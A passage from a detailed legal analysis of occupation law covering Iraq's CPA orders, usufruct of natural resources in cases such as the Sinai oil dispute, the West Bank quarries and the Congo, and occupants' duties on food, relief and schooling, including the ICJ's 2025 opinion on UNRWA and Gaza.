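| Best available reason | Security | Population's benefit | Orderly government |
| Similar law in the US or Britain | No | Broadly yes | An income tax, but at much higher top rates |
| Smallest change that would do | Doubtful for a ban by rank | No | Doubtful |
| Easy for a later government to undo | Partly | No, once foreigners have bought companies | Yes |

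Order 1 has the best reason behind it but fails Dinstein's test, which shows that the test is a poor guide to security measures. Neither the United States nor Britain had a similar law at home, because neither had just overthrown a one-party state there. Breaking up an organisation that had run the old regime's security services was plausibly essential to the occupants' safety, and the Convention lets an occupant remove public officials. But the order was too broad. A hospital director who had joined the party to get promoted could lose his post without anyone finding that he was dangerous, and any exception was at Bremer's discretion.

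The investment order, by contrast, passes Dinstein's test, since both occupants were fairly open to foreign investors, but Sassòli considers it a clear violation. Neither human rights nor the working of the economy required it, and it affected the Iraqi people's right to dispose of their own wealth. A ruined economy's need for capital might justify admitting foreign investors to particular sectors for a time, but it hardly shows that full foreign ownership across most of the economy was essential before Iraqis had elected anyone.

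Order 49 is harder to judge. Under Article 48 of the Hague Regulations, an occupant that collects taxes must follow the existing rules as far as possible. In 1942 the jurist Ernst Feilchenfeld argued that an occupant may revise taxes in a long occupation, because the lawful government would have done so too. But the CPA lasted little more than a year, and its stated aim was "an efficient and modern income tax system". The older worry was that occupants would use taxes to exploit the inhabitants, which a tax cut does not do. But how much the state should collect, and from whom, is a political choice, and the order would be lawful only if smaller repairs could not make the existing tax system work. The test of "similar law at home" is also too vague. The order passes if it is enough that both occupants taxed incomes, but fails if the rates must be similar, because neither had a ceiling anywhere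 near 15 per cent.

### What Resolution 1483 authorised

On 22 May 2003 the UN Security Council (2003) adopted Resolution 1483, which recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers. It called on them to promote the Iraqi people's welfare "through the effective administration of the territory" and to work towards conditions in which Iraqis could freely decide their political future. It also called on everyone concerned to comply fully with the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations. In coordination with the occupying powers, a UN Special Representative was to assist the Iraqis by promoting economic reconstruction and encouraging legal and judicial reform.

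British government lawyers advised in June 2003 that the resolution authorised reforms beyond the limits of the Hague and Geneva rules, though some of them required coordination with the Special Representative. That November the British Foreign Secretary told Parliament that the resolution gave the investment order's policy goals a sound legal basis. Zwanenburg thinks the resolution may have loosened some limits, because its goals included political and economic transformation. He also points out that states relied on the Council instead of the law of occupation to justify several of their measures, which suggests they thought the law of occupation did not permit those measures.

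Sassòli accepts that the Council can authorise wider reforms, as it does for UN missions, but he thinks it must do so explicitly. The resolution repeats the duty to obey the Hague Regulations, so it is hard to read as permission to ignore them. Its passages on reconstruction and legal reform also gave those tasks to the Special Representative. The first Special Representative, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, had died in a bombing a month before the CPA issued the investment order.

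Sassòli has the better reading. The resolution confirmed that the occupants could govern and set goals for them, but it did not suspend Article 43. It also came six days after Order 1, so the law of occupation had to be the order's legal basis when Bremer signed it.

### Replacing a bad legal order

Lawyers call an occupation "transformative" when the occupant sets out to replace the political or economic system it finds. Supporters of such occupations argue that the conservation principle assumes a legal order worth conserving. When Schwenk wrote in 1945, as Allied armies were entering Germany, the orthodox view was that an occupant could not overturn a country's institutions. One writer had concluded that the Allies broke the law by abolishing fascism in Sicily. Schwenk thought that conclusion absurd, and argued that the Allies could close the Nazi People's Court, which punished political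 crimes, because the system behind it was a permanent threat to their troops. After the invasion of Iraq, the American lawyer David Scheffer made the broader criticism that the law of occupation is ill suited to rebuilding a state after a tyranny.

The usual precedents are the Allied occupations of Germany and Japan, where the reforms lasted and few people now regret them. Sassòli doubts that they prove much. The two regimes were exceptionally criminal, and governments at the time thought that the law of occupation no longer applied after an unconditional surrender. Occupiers can't rely on that argument now, because the 1949 Convention continues to apply after the fighting stops.

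Opponents of transformation object to letting the occupant decide which laws are bad, and they can do so without defending the old laws. The occupant judges for itself whether a change is necessary, and usually nobody can overrule it until it has left. Fedor de Martens's defence of Russia's overhaul of Bulgaria rested on real suffering, but it was also convenient for Russia. An occupant that may reform whatever it finds unjust has the powers of a sovereign without the inhabitants' consent. Dinstein would leave fundamental institutions to the territory's own sovereign, because structures that an occupant introduces as temporary may become permanent. Zwanenburg adds that looser rules could encourage governments to invade to bring about regime change.

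The two sides agree more about repealing laws than about replacing them. An occupant can repeal a law that persecutes a minority without choosing between competing political or economic systems, since no acceptable legal order would contain that law. But a free people could reasonably choose either a market or a planned economy, and either a federal or a unitary state. Under Sassòli's approach, an occupant could repeal the persecutory law but would have to leave most choices about the country's political and economic system to the inhabitants.

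Some choices cannot wait. An occupant that abolishes a court, for example, has to send the court's cases somewhere. Sassòli accepts that the occupant must then use its own discretion until the inhabitants can decide for themselves. In Iraq, however, the occupants' legislation stayed in force after they handed over authority in June 2004, so Iraqis who disliked an order had to repeal it. Sassòli also holds that his limits still apply when an occupant works through a local body it controls, such as the Governing Council that the CPA set up in July 2003.

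## Managing property and natural resources without owning them

An occupant takes over a state's property along with its government, so it has to collect the rent on public offices, manage the state forests and decide whether the mines stay open. Article 55 of the Hague Regulations lets the occupant do this only as a usufructuary, which means it must leave the capital intact.

### From Roman farms to Article 55

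Usufruct comes from Roman private law. A man could leave his farm to his children and give his widow the usufruct of it for life. She could live there and sell each year's harvest, but not the farm itself. Nihreieva (2024), in *Establishing the Obligations of the Occupier Concerning the Exploitation of Natural Resources*, describes usufruct as ownership without the power to transfer or mortgage the thing, leaving the holder free to use it and take its fruits.

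Some things, such as wine, are useless to a person who may not consume them. The Romans devised a "quasi-usufruct" for these, under which the holder gave security at the start and replaced what he had consumed at the end (Clagett and Johnson 1978, *May Israel as a Belligerent Occupant Lawfully Exploit Previously Unexploited Oil Resources*).

Earlier rules gave armies more freedom. The Lieber Code, which the Union army followed in the American Civil War, let a victorious army keep all the revenue from an enemy government's land, although title to the land was suspended. The draft before the Brussels conference of 1874 gave the occupying army the right to use public buildings, land and forests. The delegates added the standard of usufruct, and the Hague conferences kept it.

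A private usufruct normally rests on the owner's consent, whereas an occupant takes its usufruct by force. A private owner can also go to court. Under the German civil code, the owner of a mine can demand a plan that limits how fast the usufructuary works it, and a court can impose one if the two disagree. Clagett and Johnson point out that a displaced sovereign has no way to insist on such a plan.

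### Which rule covers which property

The usufruct rule applies only to public land and buildings, so an occupant first has to sort what it finds.

| Property | What the occupant may do | Hague articles |
|---|---|---|
| Private property | Must respect it and may not confiscate it. May requisition goods for its army against payment, and seize vehicles and munitions that it must later restore and pay for | 46, 52, 53 |
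| Public land, buildings and forests | May use them and take the yield, but must preserve the capital | 55 |
| Movable state property | May take cash, securities, weapons, transport and supplies that have a military use | 53 |
| Property of towns, churches, charities, schools and museums | Must treat it as private property, even if the state owns it | 56 |

The army may therefore keep a truck that it finds in a state arsenal. It may work in the finance ministry's offices but not sell them. A state university's library counts as private property. *Occupied Territory*, from The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, notes that Article 56 also forbids seizing or wilfully damaging such institutions. Article 47 prohibits pillage, whoever owns the property.

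Oil is harder to classify because pumping it turns it from immovable into movable property. In 1956 an appeal court in Singapore considered oil that Japan had taken from Dutch companies' fields in Sumatra during the Second World War. The court held that crude oil in the ground is immovable property, so it is not among the "munitions of war" that an occupant may seize from private owners. Most commentators also classify state-owned oil in the ground as immovable, which brings it under Article 55. Otherwise an occupant could pump a state's entire reserves and claim the barrels as movable state property.

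### What a forest yields

Suppose an occupied state owns a forest of 10,000 trees that grows by 3 per cent a year. The forest adds 300 trees a year, so the occupant can fell 300 annually and still hand back 10,000 when it leaves. If it fells 500 a year instead, 9,800 trees remain after the first year. The smaller forest then adds 294 trees, so 9,594 remain after the second. About 7,700 remain after ten years, and none after 31.

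France's highest court applied this limit in 1927, in a case from the First World War. A contractor named Falck had cut trees in a public forest under contracts with the German authorities, in breach of French forestry regulations. A court in Nancy ruled for him, citing the necessities of modern warfare. The highest court reversed that decision, holding that the occupant and its contractors had to observe the felling limits in force before the occupation.

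An occupant that cuts no more than a forest's annual yield is still limited in how it may use the timber. The Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that an occupied country's economy can be required to bear only the expenses of the occupation, and only as far as it reasonably can. On this view, an occupant may heat its barracks with the wood or sell it to pay for local administration, but may not send it home to supply its own builders. Dinstein notes that some lawyers would let an occupant use the yield outside the territory. The tribunal's view is more convincing because the tribunal read Article 55 together with the rules on taxes and requisitions, which also limit what an occupant may take to what the army and the territory need.

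### Minerals as capital

An oil field doesn't replenish itself, so if the occupant may take only what the property replaces, it may take no oil, however large the field. The same goes for stone from a quarry, since every tonne removed reduces the capital.

Roman lawyers let a usufructuary dig for minerals, and even open new mines, partly because many of them believed metals grew back. A German commentary of 1741 still had a chapter entitled "All Metals are Renewed". A South African court said in 1907 that the Roman rule might have suited an age of slow digging, but that modern drills and explosives could leave the owner with "an exhausted farm".

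European legal systems have differed on what a usufructuary may take from a mine. The French civil code lets a usufructuary work mines that were already open when the usufruct began, but not open new ones. English law has a similar "open mine" rule for life tenants, who hold land only until they die. The Spanish code generally denies a usufructuary even the output of working mines unless the grant includes it. Prussia's supreme court held in 1846 that extracted minerals were capital, so the usufructuary could keep only the interest on their value. If ore sold for $100 million and the money earned 4 per cent, the usufructuary could spend $4 million a year but had to return the $100 million when the usufruct ended.

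The Prussian solution is the most faithful to the idea of usufruct, because it replaces the capital taken from the ground with money in a bank. In *Oil Exploitation in Occupied Territory*, Paust proposes a similar arrangement for cases where sovereignty is in dispute. A court could order the occupant to pay the value of any oil it had no right to extract into a trust for whoever turns out to be the rightful sovereign.

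### The Sinai oil dispute

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and took over its oil wells. By 1974 the fields at Abu Rudeis were reportedly meeting 55 per cent of Israel's oil needs. In 1975 Israel agreed to return them, after the United States promised to make oil available to it. Israel then began drilling in the eastern Gulf of Suez, in an area where Egypt had already granted a concession to a subsidiary of the American company Amoco. In November 1977 it announced a commercial oil discovery.

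The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Law on Israel's Right to Develop New Oil Fields* (1977), dated 1 October 1976, set out the American government's objection to the new wells. Paust summarises the American position as allowing an occupant to keep working existing wells at about the previous rate, since the owner had in effect set that rate as a standard, but requiring it to use the oil for its occupying army or the local population. *Off-Shore Oil Exploration by a Belligerent Occupant* (Gerson, 1977) quotes the memorandum's practical argument against looser rules, which was that free access to resources would be "an incentive to territorial occupation by a country needing raw materials" and would discourage the occupant from leaving.

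Israel replied with its Foreign Ministry's *Memorandum of law on the Right to Develop New Oil Fields* (1978), dated 1 August 1977, which interpreted the law as forbidding little more than the wanton dissipation of resources. Gerson also supported this test. Clagett and Johnson, who report and answer several of the memorandum's arguments, object that the test sets no measurable limit for minerals. With timber, waste begins when felling outpaces growth, but there is no equivalent rate for oil. Paust adds that the test shifts the burden of proof from the occupant, which would otherwise have to show that it needs the oil, to the sovereign, which has to show that the occupant is squandering it.

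The Israeli memorandum also called the distinction between old and new wells arbitrary, because neighbouring wells often draw on the same underground pool. Clagett and Johnson reply that more wells empty a pool faster, so a ban on new ones still protects the owner. Their reply is sound, but by the same reasoning the old wells were using up capital too.

Israel's best argument was that a complete ban on new wells could ruin a territory that depended on its oil. Clagett and Johnson accept that need can justify taking resources, but they base that power on the occupant's duty under Article 43 to maintain public order and civil life. The lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht had given the example of a district where mining was the only work available. Under their reading, the occupant has to prove the need in each case, whereas under Israel's it could treat any new field as part of its ordinary yield.

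By the time of the dispute, lawyers had three answers to choose from:

- **No extraction.** This follows most strictly from the duty to preserve capital. The nineteenth-century Belgian jurist François Laurent asked of private usufruct how someone who must conserve the ground could have a right to work its mines. Few writers on occupation go this far, since closing a working mine costs local people their jobs and may ruin the equipment.
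- **Existing sites at the old rate.** The State Department took this position, as did Clagett and Johnson. Sabel (2022), in *The Legality of Israeli Exploitation of Oil from Sinai*, considers it uncontroversial that Israel could make reasonable use of the existing state-owned wells.
- **New sites for the population's benefit.** Gerhard von Glahn, an authority on occupation, wrote in 1957 that normally only the legitimate sovereign could grant new concessions, but that local conditions might make it desirable for an occupant to do so in the inhabitants' interest. The Israeli memorandum was broader, because it did not limit new drilling to cases of local need.

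The old-rate rule is a compromise. An old well depletes a field just as a new one does, but outsiders can check compliance by comparing output with pre-invasion figures. Sabel's conclusion still leaves a question about the purpose of the pumping. Sinai had about 130,000 inhabitants in 1966, and they and the Israeli garrison can hardly have needed more than half as much oil as all of Israel. Gerson's figures suggest that Abu Rudeis saved Israel roughly $500 million in 1974. Israel's 1977 budget allocated about $44 million to civil defence and all the occupied areas together, and Clagett and Johnson concluded that the occupation's costs would take many years to match the value of the oil.

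### The West Bank quarries

In 2009 the human rights organisation Yesh Din asked Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, to stop Israeli companies from quarrying in the West Bank. It argued that quarrying uses up capital, and that an occupant could at most keep working quarries that were open before the occupation. Most of the Israeli quarries dated from the mid-1970s or later. The court rejected the petition on 26 December 2011 (*HCJ 2164/09*).

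The judgment describes ten Israeli-owned quarries, eight of them active, in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control. According to the military's Civil Administration, about 94 per cent of these quarries' output went to Israel. Yesh Din's page on the case, *HCJ 2164/09*, cites an Interior Ministry document that puts the share at 75 per cent. Quarries in the West Bank, including Palestinian ones, supplied about a quarter of the quarry material that Israel's construction industry used. The Israeli quarries employed some 200 Palestinians, and their operators paid about 25 million shekels in royalties in 2009.

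The court declined to intervene because it found the petition too general and too late, and because Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization had agreed in 1995 to keep the quarries open until they negotiated a final settlement. It still considered the merits. It accepted the state's estimate that 30 more years of supplying Israel would use about half a per cent of the area's mining potential of 65.1 billion tons, and held that this did not deplete the capital. It also held that a long occupation requires economic development, and that the quarries helped the population through jobs, building materials and royalties.

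The depletion figure is a weak basis for the ruling. The state forecast that Israel would take an average of 7.2 million tons a year for 15 years and then 11.2 million a year for another 15, or 276 million tons in all. This is under half a per cent of the total deposit, but none of it will be replaced. A trustee who spends half a per cent of a fund's principal has still spent principal. This test would also mean that an occupant could remove more from a larger deposit.

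The court also relied on American, British and Canadian military manuals. The American and British manuals allow an occupant to work mines, but the passages in the judgment do not cover opening new ones, and the British manual limits mining to what is "necessary or usual". The court acknowledged that scholars disagreed about new sites, but ruled in Israel's favour on this point largely because the occupation had lasted so long.

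An essay on Jadaliyya criticised this "dynamic" reading of usufruct. A paper published by Adalah, a legal centre for Arab rights in Israel, objected that treating the quarries as a political matter put them beyond judicial review. Yesh Din's lawyer, Michael Sfard, said he was surprised by the claim that the Palestinian Authority had agreed to the quarrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Court rejects petition to halt Israeli mining in W. Bank*. In a news report archived by Global Policy Forum, he called the quarrying pillage.

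While the case was pending, the petition did lead Israel to begin recording the quarry revenue separately and to set it aside for the Civil Administration's work for the residents. It also led officials to recommend against approving new quarries that would mainly supply Israel. The companies' profits still went to their owners.

### Pillage in the Congo

An occupant can breach Article 55 without committing pillage. If it may fell 300 trees but fells 320, and spends the money on a local clinic, it has mismanaged the forest, but hardly anyone would call that pillage. Shipping the timber home for profit is much closer. BADIL (2022), a Palestinian advocacy organisation, argues that any use beyond the needs of the occupying army and the population falls under the ban on pillage in Article 47. The distinction matters because the Nuremberg Charter made the plunder of public or private property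 a war crime, for which individuals can go to prison.

The International Court of Justice dealt with a clearer case in its 2005 judgment on the Congo. It found that Ugandan soldiers, including very senior officers, had looted and exploited Congolese natural resources. Uganda was liable even though the court did not find that its government had a policy of exploiting the resources or had invaded to get them. A state answers for its army's conduct, and Ugandan commanders had failed to stop the looting. Uganda also had to prevent looting by private persons in Ituri, which it occupied.

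The Congo had also invoked permanent sovereignty over natural resources, the principle that a people controls its own natural wealth. The court accepted the principle as customary law but did not think it covered looting by members of an invading army. It relied on the ban on pillage instead.

Uganda and the Congo never agreed on compensation, so the International Court of Justice set it in its *Judgment of 9 February 2022*. The court awarded $325 million, including $60 million for natural resources. According to Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*, the judges were unanimous on the natural resources award, which covered gold, diamonds, coltan, coffee, timber and wildlife. They rejected a separate claim for deforestation because the evidence did not allow even an approximate estimate of the damage. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion in total, according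 to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages*. Ventura's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* lists five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026, more than 23 years after Uganda's troops left.

### The 2024 opinion on natural resources

Article 55 mentions forests and farmland but not oil, minerals or water. In its 2024 opinion on the Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice applied the article to natural resources in general. An occupant must safeguard their capital, use no more than the occupation requires and avoid harming the environment. The court found that Israel had broken these rules by diverting a large share of the territory's resources to its own population, including settlers.

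The court also found that Israel had violated the Palestinian people's permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. In the Congo case it had declined to apply that principle to looting by soldiers, but here it was judging a long-standing state policy. The opinion did not settle the old argument over whether an occupant may ever open a new mine. But it makes the 2011 quarries judgment hard to defend, because nearly all the stone from the Israeli quarries went to the occupant's own economy, even if the quarries extracted only a small fraction of the deposit.

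Neither Article 55 nor the 2024 opinion specifies how an occupant should find out what the inhabitants want done with their resources. Nihreieva notes that the law of occupation contains no explicit duty to consult them, although European courts, relying on self-determination, have required the consent of the people of Western Sahara before trade agreements can cover the territory.

### What an auditor would look for

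To check whether an occupant has preserved the capital, an auditor would first need an inventory from the start of the occupation, the earlier rate of extraction, and records of what has been removed since. Israel did not register quarry revenue separately until after Yesh Din's petition, more than 30 years after commercial quarrying began. In Iraq, by contrast, Resolution 1483 directed oil revenue into a fund with outside auditors. Missing records also make it harder to hold a wrongdoer liable later, as the Congo's failed deforestation claim shows.

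The next question is how much of the sale price returns to the territory as wages, royalties and taxes, and who spends it. This reveals more than the share exported, because a territory may need foreign customers. About 80 per cent of the output of Palestinian quarries in the West Bank also went to Israel. Even when royalties are spent on the territory, the population gains nothing if they only replace money the occupant was already spending there, because its minerals are then funding the occupant's administration.

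Auditors should look closely at new concessions that are likely to outlast the occupation. The American field manual says that a lease of public property should not extend beyond the end of the war, and the British manual rules out commitments that outlast the occupation. Clagett and Johnson consider it indisputable that any rights an occupant creates over public land end when it leaves. A company with a 25-year licence from an occupant may therefore lose it when the occupation ends, and a company that expects this has a strong incentive to extract as much as it can beforehand. If the company expects to keep its licence, the auditor should ask what the occupant has told it about leaving.

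## Providing food, health care and schooling

A territory may be unable to feed itself even if the occupant keeps its farms and mines intact. The Hague Regulations do not expressly require the occupant to feed the inhabitants. The Fourth Geneva Convention added that duty in 1949, along with duties concerning hospitals and children. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, added further duties.

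| Subject | Rule | What the occupant must do | Limit stated in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medical supplies | Geneva Article 55 | Ensure them, and bring them in if local resources are inadequate | "To the fullest extent of the means available to it" |
| Hospitals, public health and hygiene | Geneva Article 56 | Maintain them with the help of national and local authorities | Same as for food |
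| Children's care and education | Geneva Article 50 | Help the institutions responsible to work properly | None |
| Clothing, bedding, shelter, objects for worship | Protocol I, Article 69 | Ensure them without discrimination | Same as for food |
| Relief from outside | Geneva Article 59 | Agree to it and facilitate it when supplies fall short | None on agreeing; "all the means at its disposal" for facilitating |

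An administrator would start with the food and medicine already in the territory. The occupying army may take these only for its own troops and administrators, and only after taking the civilians' needs into account. It must also pay fair value. If what remains is not enough, the occupant must import the rest.

Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I. But in its 2025 opinion on aid to the Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice held that the list of supplies in the protocol's Article 69 reflects customary law, so Israel has to provide them anyway.

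Another clause of the Convention, read literally, would end the duties in Articles 50, 55 and 56 one year after the general close of military operations but keep Article 59 in force. The ICRC thinks this clause has little practical relevance, because an army can seldom hold foreign land without continuing military operations.

### Effort, result and cost

Like the duty to restore public order, the duties in Articles 55 and 56 are duties of effort, so the occupant does not break them merely by failing. It must fulfil them "to the fullest extent of the means available to it", which Mačák reads as an allowance for logistical and financial difficulties. If a storm closes the only port and the bread runs out, the occupant has not broken Article 55, provided it used the roads, aircraft and money it had. The means are the occupant's own, so a rich state cannot use the poverty of the territory it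 occupies as an excuse.

The qualifier limits only the duty to provide. According to the court, Articles 55 and 56 also require an occupant not to impede supplies or health services, and a lack of means cannot excuse a blockade.

None of these articles explicitly states who pays. Under the Hague Regulations, an occupant that collects the territory's taxes must cover the costs of administration as the lawful government did, so nurses' wages come first from local revenue. The occupant must cover the remaining cost because it has to use the "means available to it". It can still let shops sell food, since its duty is to ensure that there is food to buy and that people who cannot pay are fed.

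Foreign donors have paid for much of the food, health care and schooling in the Palestinian territory. In June 1967 the refugee agency UNRWA agreed with Israel to continue its aid, and Israel agreed to exempt the agency's goods from customs duties and to provide free storage, unloading and transport. The United Nations text of the 2025 opinion reproduces this agreement. By 2023 UNRWA had more than 17,000 staff in the territory. In Gaza it taught about 300,000 children and treated some 900,000 patients.

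The occupant can delegate the work in this way, but it keeps the responsibility. According to Mačák, the same is true of private contractors, and the occupant fails in its own duty if a contractor distributes food selectively or delivers too little.

### Running hospitals

Article 56 covers hospitals, sanitation and measures against epidemics. The occupant must keep the existing health service working and let medical staff do their jobs, but it does not have to replace the service with its own doctors. It may requisition a civilian hospital only temporarily, when it urgently needs to treat wounded soldiers, and only if it arranges care for the patients already there.

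A hospital also needs non-medical supplies. The ICRC's *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support their functioning* (2025) includes electricity, fuel and water among the supplies that a warring party must actively help to deliver. How much help it must give depends on its capacity and the security situation. An occupant that lets in medicine but holds back engine oil may therefore breach its duty.

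### Accepting relief from outside

If "the whole or part" of the population is inadequately supplied, Article 59 requires the occupant to agree to relief from other states or impartial humanitarian organisations. The court called this duty unconditional. The occupant may still search consignments and set times and routes, but it may not use these powers to obstruct delivery. Mačák adds that arbitrary refusal or delay may amount to the war crime of wilfully impeding relief supplies.

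Article 60 prevents the occupant from treating relief as a substitute for its own efforts. Suppose a town of 100,000 people needs half a kilogram of flour per person per day, or 50 tonnes. Local mills produce 20 tonnes and the occupant's trucks can bring another 20, which leaves the town 10 tonnes short. If an aid agency offers those 10 tonnes, the occupant must accept them, but it may not use the agency's arrival as a reason to withdraw its own trucks. If the agency runs out of money a month later, the occupant must again look for a way to cover the shortfall.

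### The court's opinion of October 2025

On 28 October 2024 Israel's parliament passed laws that banned UNRWA from working in territory that Israel claims and forbade Israeli officials to have any contact with the agency. In December the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had, as an occupying power and as a UN member, regarding the work of the UN, other organisations and other states in the Palestinian territory. The question expressly included supplies essential to the population's survival.

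The Assembly did not ask whether Israel had broken the law, so the court set out Israel's duties without ruling on breaches, but it remarked that Israel's conduct raised "serious concerns". It also had to decide one disputed fact, whether supplies were inadequate, because Article 59 applies only if they are.

Israel maintained that the aid entering Gaza since late May 2025 "far exceeded Gaza's immediate civilian needs". The court relied on evidence of what had happened to the inhabitants. In May 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), an international system for measuring hunger, had reported that half a million people faced starvation. On 21 August OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, counted 204 deaths related to malnutrition since 1 July, including 51 children. The next day the IPC confirmed famine in the area around Gaza City. Israel said the famine report's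 methods were flawed and its data selective.

The court found that Gaza's population had been inadequately supplied. Most of its evidence came from UN bodies, and the UN had a stake in the case. But Israel's main counter-evidence was the amount of aid that had entered Gaza, which does not show who received it. The court held that an occupant must also use all its means to ensure that relief reaches people regularly, fairly and without violence. Israel had been distributing food through the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private body with a few sites, mainly in southern Gaza. By early September, OCHA had recorded more than 2,100 Palestinians killed while seeking aid near those sites or along convoy routes. Israel described such events as "exceptional and unfortunate incidents" and blamed Hamas for disrupting the distribution.

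Israel also invoked its security. The court replied that security is not "a free-standing exception" to the law of occupation, and that an occupant must base each restriction on a specific rule and apply it in good faith. One such rule lets an occupant search trucks. Article 60 lets an occupant divert relief to another use only when urgently necessary, in the population's interest and with the consent of the neutral state that represents the other side. Article 63 permits temporary and exceptional limits on relief societies for urgent security reasons. None of these rules permits an occupant to suspend all humanitarian work in a territory.

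The hardest part of the case concerned UNRWA. Article 59 protects only impartial organisations, and Israel argued that an occupant need not admit one it cannot trust. Israel alleged that at least 1,462 of UNRWA's employees in Gaza, nearly 12 per cent, belonged to Hamas or other armed groups. UN investigators had investigated 19 employees over the attacks of 7 October 2023, and the UN dismissed nine of them.

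The court held that an occupant's opinion of an organisation does not settle whether the organisation is impartial. Impartiality means giving aid without discrimination, and the court saw no evidence that UNRWA had discriminated. Neutrality, which means not taking sides in the conflict, matters only as evidence of impartiality. The court found Israel's membership figures unsubstantiated, and did not think nine dismissals showed that an agency with 17,000 local staff had taken sides.

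Israel's worry is reasonable, since an occupant should not have to let its enemy run the food supply. The court accepted that an occupant may normally choose which organisations to work with. But for about ten weeks in the spring of 2025, Israel blocked all aid and had no replacement system in place. The court concluded that nobody could replace UNRWA at short notice, and that in these circumstances Israel had to facilitate UNRWA's relief work. The answer could be different if there were a tested replacement with a proper transition plan.

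In the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), all eleven judges agreed that Israel must ensure the population has the essential supplies of daily life, including food, water, shelter, fuel and medical care, and must not use starvation as a method of warfare. The duty to agree to relief schemes passed by ten votes to one, with Vice-President Julia Sebutinde against. That was the only clause on humanitarian law that she opposed, and the only one that names UNRWA. She also voted against the clauses on human rights, cooperation with the UN and the UN's legal immunities.

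Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion as political. Israel later banned several major aid organisations from working in Gaza.

### Supplies to Gaza since the opinion

Conditions improved after the ceasefire of October 2025. In July 2026 the IPC found that acute malnutrition had fallen significantly, especially among children (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements*, 2026). It credited reduced fighting and Israel's decision to let in more aid (Arab News, *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile*, 2026). Most of Gaza's 2.1 million people still did not have enough to eat. The IPC found that 1.2 million people faced high levels of acute food insecurity between mid-April and June, and expected the number to reach 1.4 million by December (Hürriyet Daily News, *1.4 mln people in Gaza may face severe food insecurity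 by year's-end*). COGAT, the Israeli military body that handles civilian affairs in the territory, rejected the findings and again criticised the method. Halabi's *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (2026) sets out its objections.

Supplies fell again in the autumn. Israel suspended deliveries from Egypt, and OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 5 November warned that this could cut the number of free meals by about 45 per cent. By the last week of November some trucks were again arriving from Egypt. Aid agencies unloaded 1,419 trucks that month, down from 2,198 in October, according to OCHA's report of 3 December. At least 26 health facilities were then within a week of running out of fuel.

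On 10 November the Israeli military said that more than 8,200 trucks of winter supplies had been allowed into Gaza (Swan, 2026, *8,200 trucks of winter supplies allowed into Gaza, IDF says*). OCHA's monthly totals cover only cargo for the UN and its partners, so the two counts measure different things. The next day Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, complained that governments had told him to wait for Israel's elections and then for a new coalition (Fletcher, *“No more delay,” UN relief chief urges immediate entry of winter supplies*). After a rainstorm killed people and flooded thousands of shelters, OCHA blamed "policy decisions" as well as the weather in its *Urgent appeal to expedite the entry of winter supplies into Gaza*. The tents, pumps and fuel in the agencies' winter plan had needed permission to enter.

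Israeli restrictions were one cause, and a shortage of money was another, because it left the agencies with less cargo ready to send. By late November donors had provided only 35.5 per cent of the UN's 2026 emergency appeal, according to OCHA. An occupant that turns away tents an agency has already bought is accountable under Article 59. If nobody has bought the tents, Article 59 does not help, but the occupant still has its own duty to provide shelter. On the court's reading, Israel therefore has to make up for missing donations as far as its means allow. The Board of Peace, an international body with a UN mandate in Gaza, also has a role in aid, but Israel still has the duties that come with controlling the crossings.

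### Keeping schools open without rewriting lessons

Article 50 requires the occupant to cooperate with the local authorities in helping schools and children's homes work properly. An occupant can breach this duty by closing roads as well as by closing schools. According to OCHA, 11 schools with about 4,450 pupils were inaccessible on 1 and 2 November 2026 during an Israeli operation in Hebron.

The occupant must also take steps to identify children and record who their parents are. It may not change a child's personal status or enlist children in its own organisations. If local institutions cannot cope, it must arrange care and education for children whom the war has orphaned or separated from their parents. Where possible, their teachers should share their nationality, language and religion. The Right to Education Initiative states the duty more broadly: the occupant must maintain the whole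 education system where local institutions cannot. It advises monitors to document any change in the curriculum or the language of teaching.

The Convention does not mention the curriculum, but school programmes usually rest on local law. The conservation principle therefore protects them, and an occupant needs a permitted reason to change them. It could add a lesson on avoiding landmines, or remove a passage that urges pupils to attack its soldiers. These safety and security reasons would not justify replacing the history course or the language of instruction.

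The ICRC's 2025 Commentary draws this line more firmly, according to Dmytro Lubinets, Ukraine's parliamentary human rights commissioner. In his summary, reported in Melnychenko's *Protection of children under occupation*, an occupant may not "re-educate" a child to adopt the occupant's identity, impose its citizenship, alter the child's documents or expose the child to a system of propaganda. Nor can it justify any of this as care or evacuation.

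Lubinets accuses Russian authorities in occupied Ukraine of moving Ukrainian children onto Russian school programmes, giving them Russian citizenship and drawing them into paramilitary groups. He speaks for one side in the war, but the European Court of Human Rights reached similar conclusions about schooling in July 2025, when it found that Russia had suppressed teaching in Ukrainian and indoctrinated pupils. Lubinets also calls the treatment of the children genocide, which is much harder to prove because it requires an intent to destroy the group as such.

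An occupant could reply that every school system teaches some national identity, that textbooks need replacing eventually, and that pupils need diplomas its own universities accept. The last argument might support an optional course or an extra examination, but it is not a reason to make a pupil who wants to study in Kyiv give up Ukrainian lessons, or to require a child to get a new passport to attend the local school.

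## Rights that people under occupation cannot give up

Under three articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention, people under occupation do not lose its protections because they, or their government, made an agreement with the occupant. Occupants have often cited such agreements to claim that a protection no longer applied. For example, a parent who accepts the occupant's passport so that a child can stay in school has, on paper, agreed to it.

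| Article | Who might give the protection away | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | States, by agreement with each other | An agreement may not worsen protected persons' situation or restrict their rights under the Convention |
| 8 | Protected persons themselves | They may "in no circumstances renounce" those rights, in part or entirely |
| 47 | The occupant, alone or with the local authorities | People keep the Convention's benefits despite any change of institutions or government, any deal with the local authorities and any annexation |

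"Rights" here covers nearly every rule meant to benefit protected persons, including the many that only describe a duty of the occupant.

### What the drafters had seen

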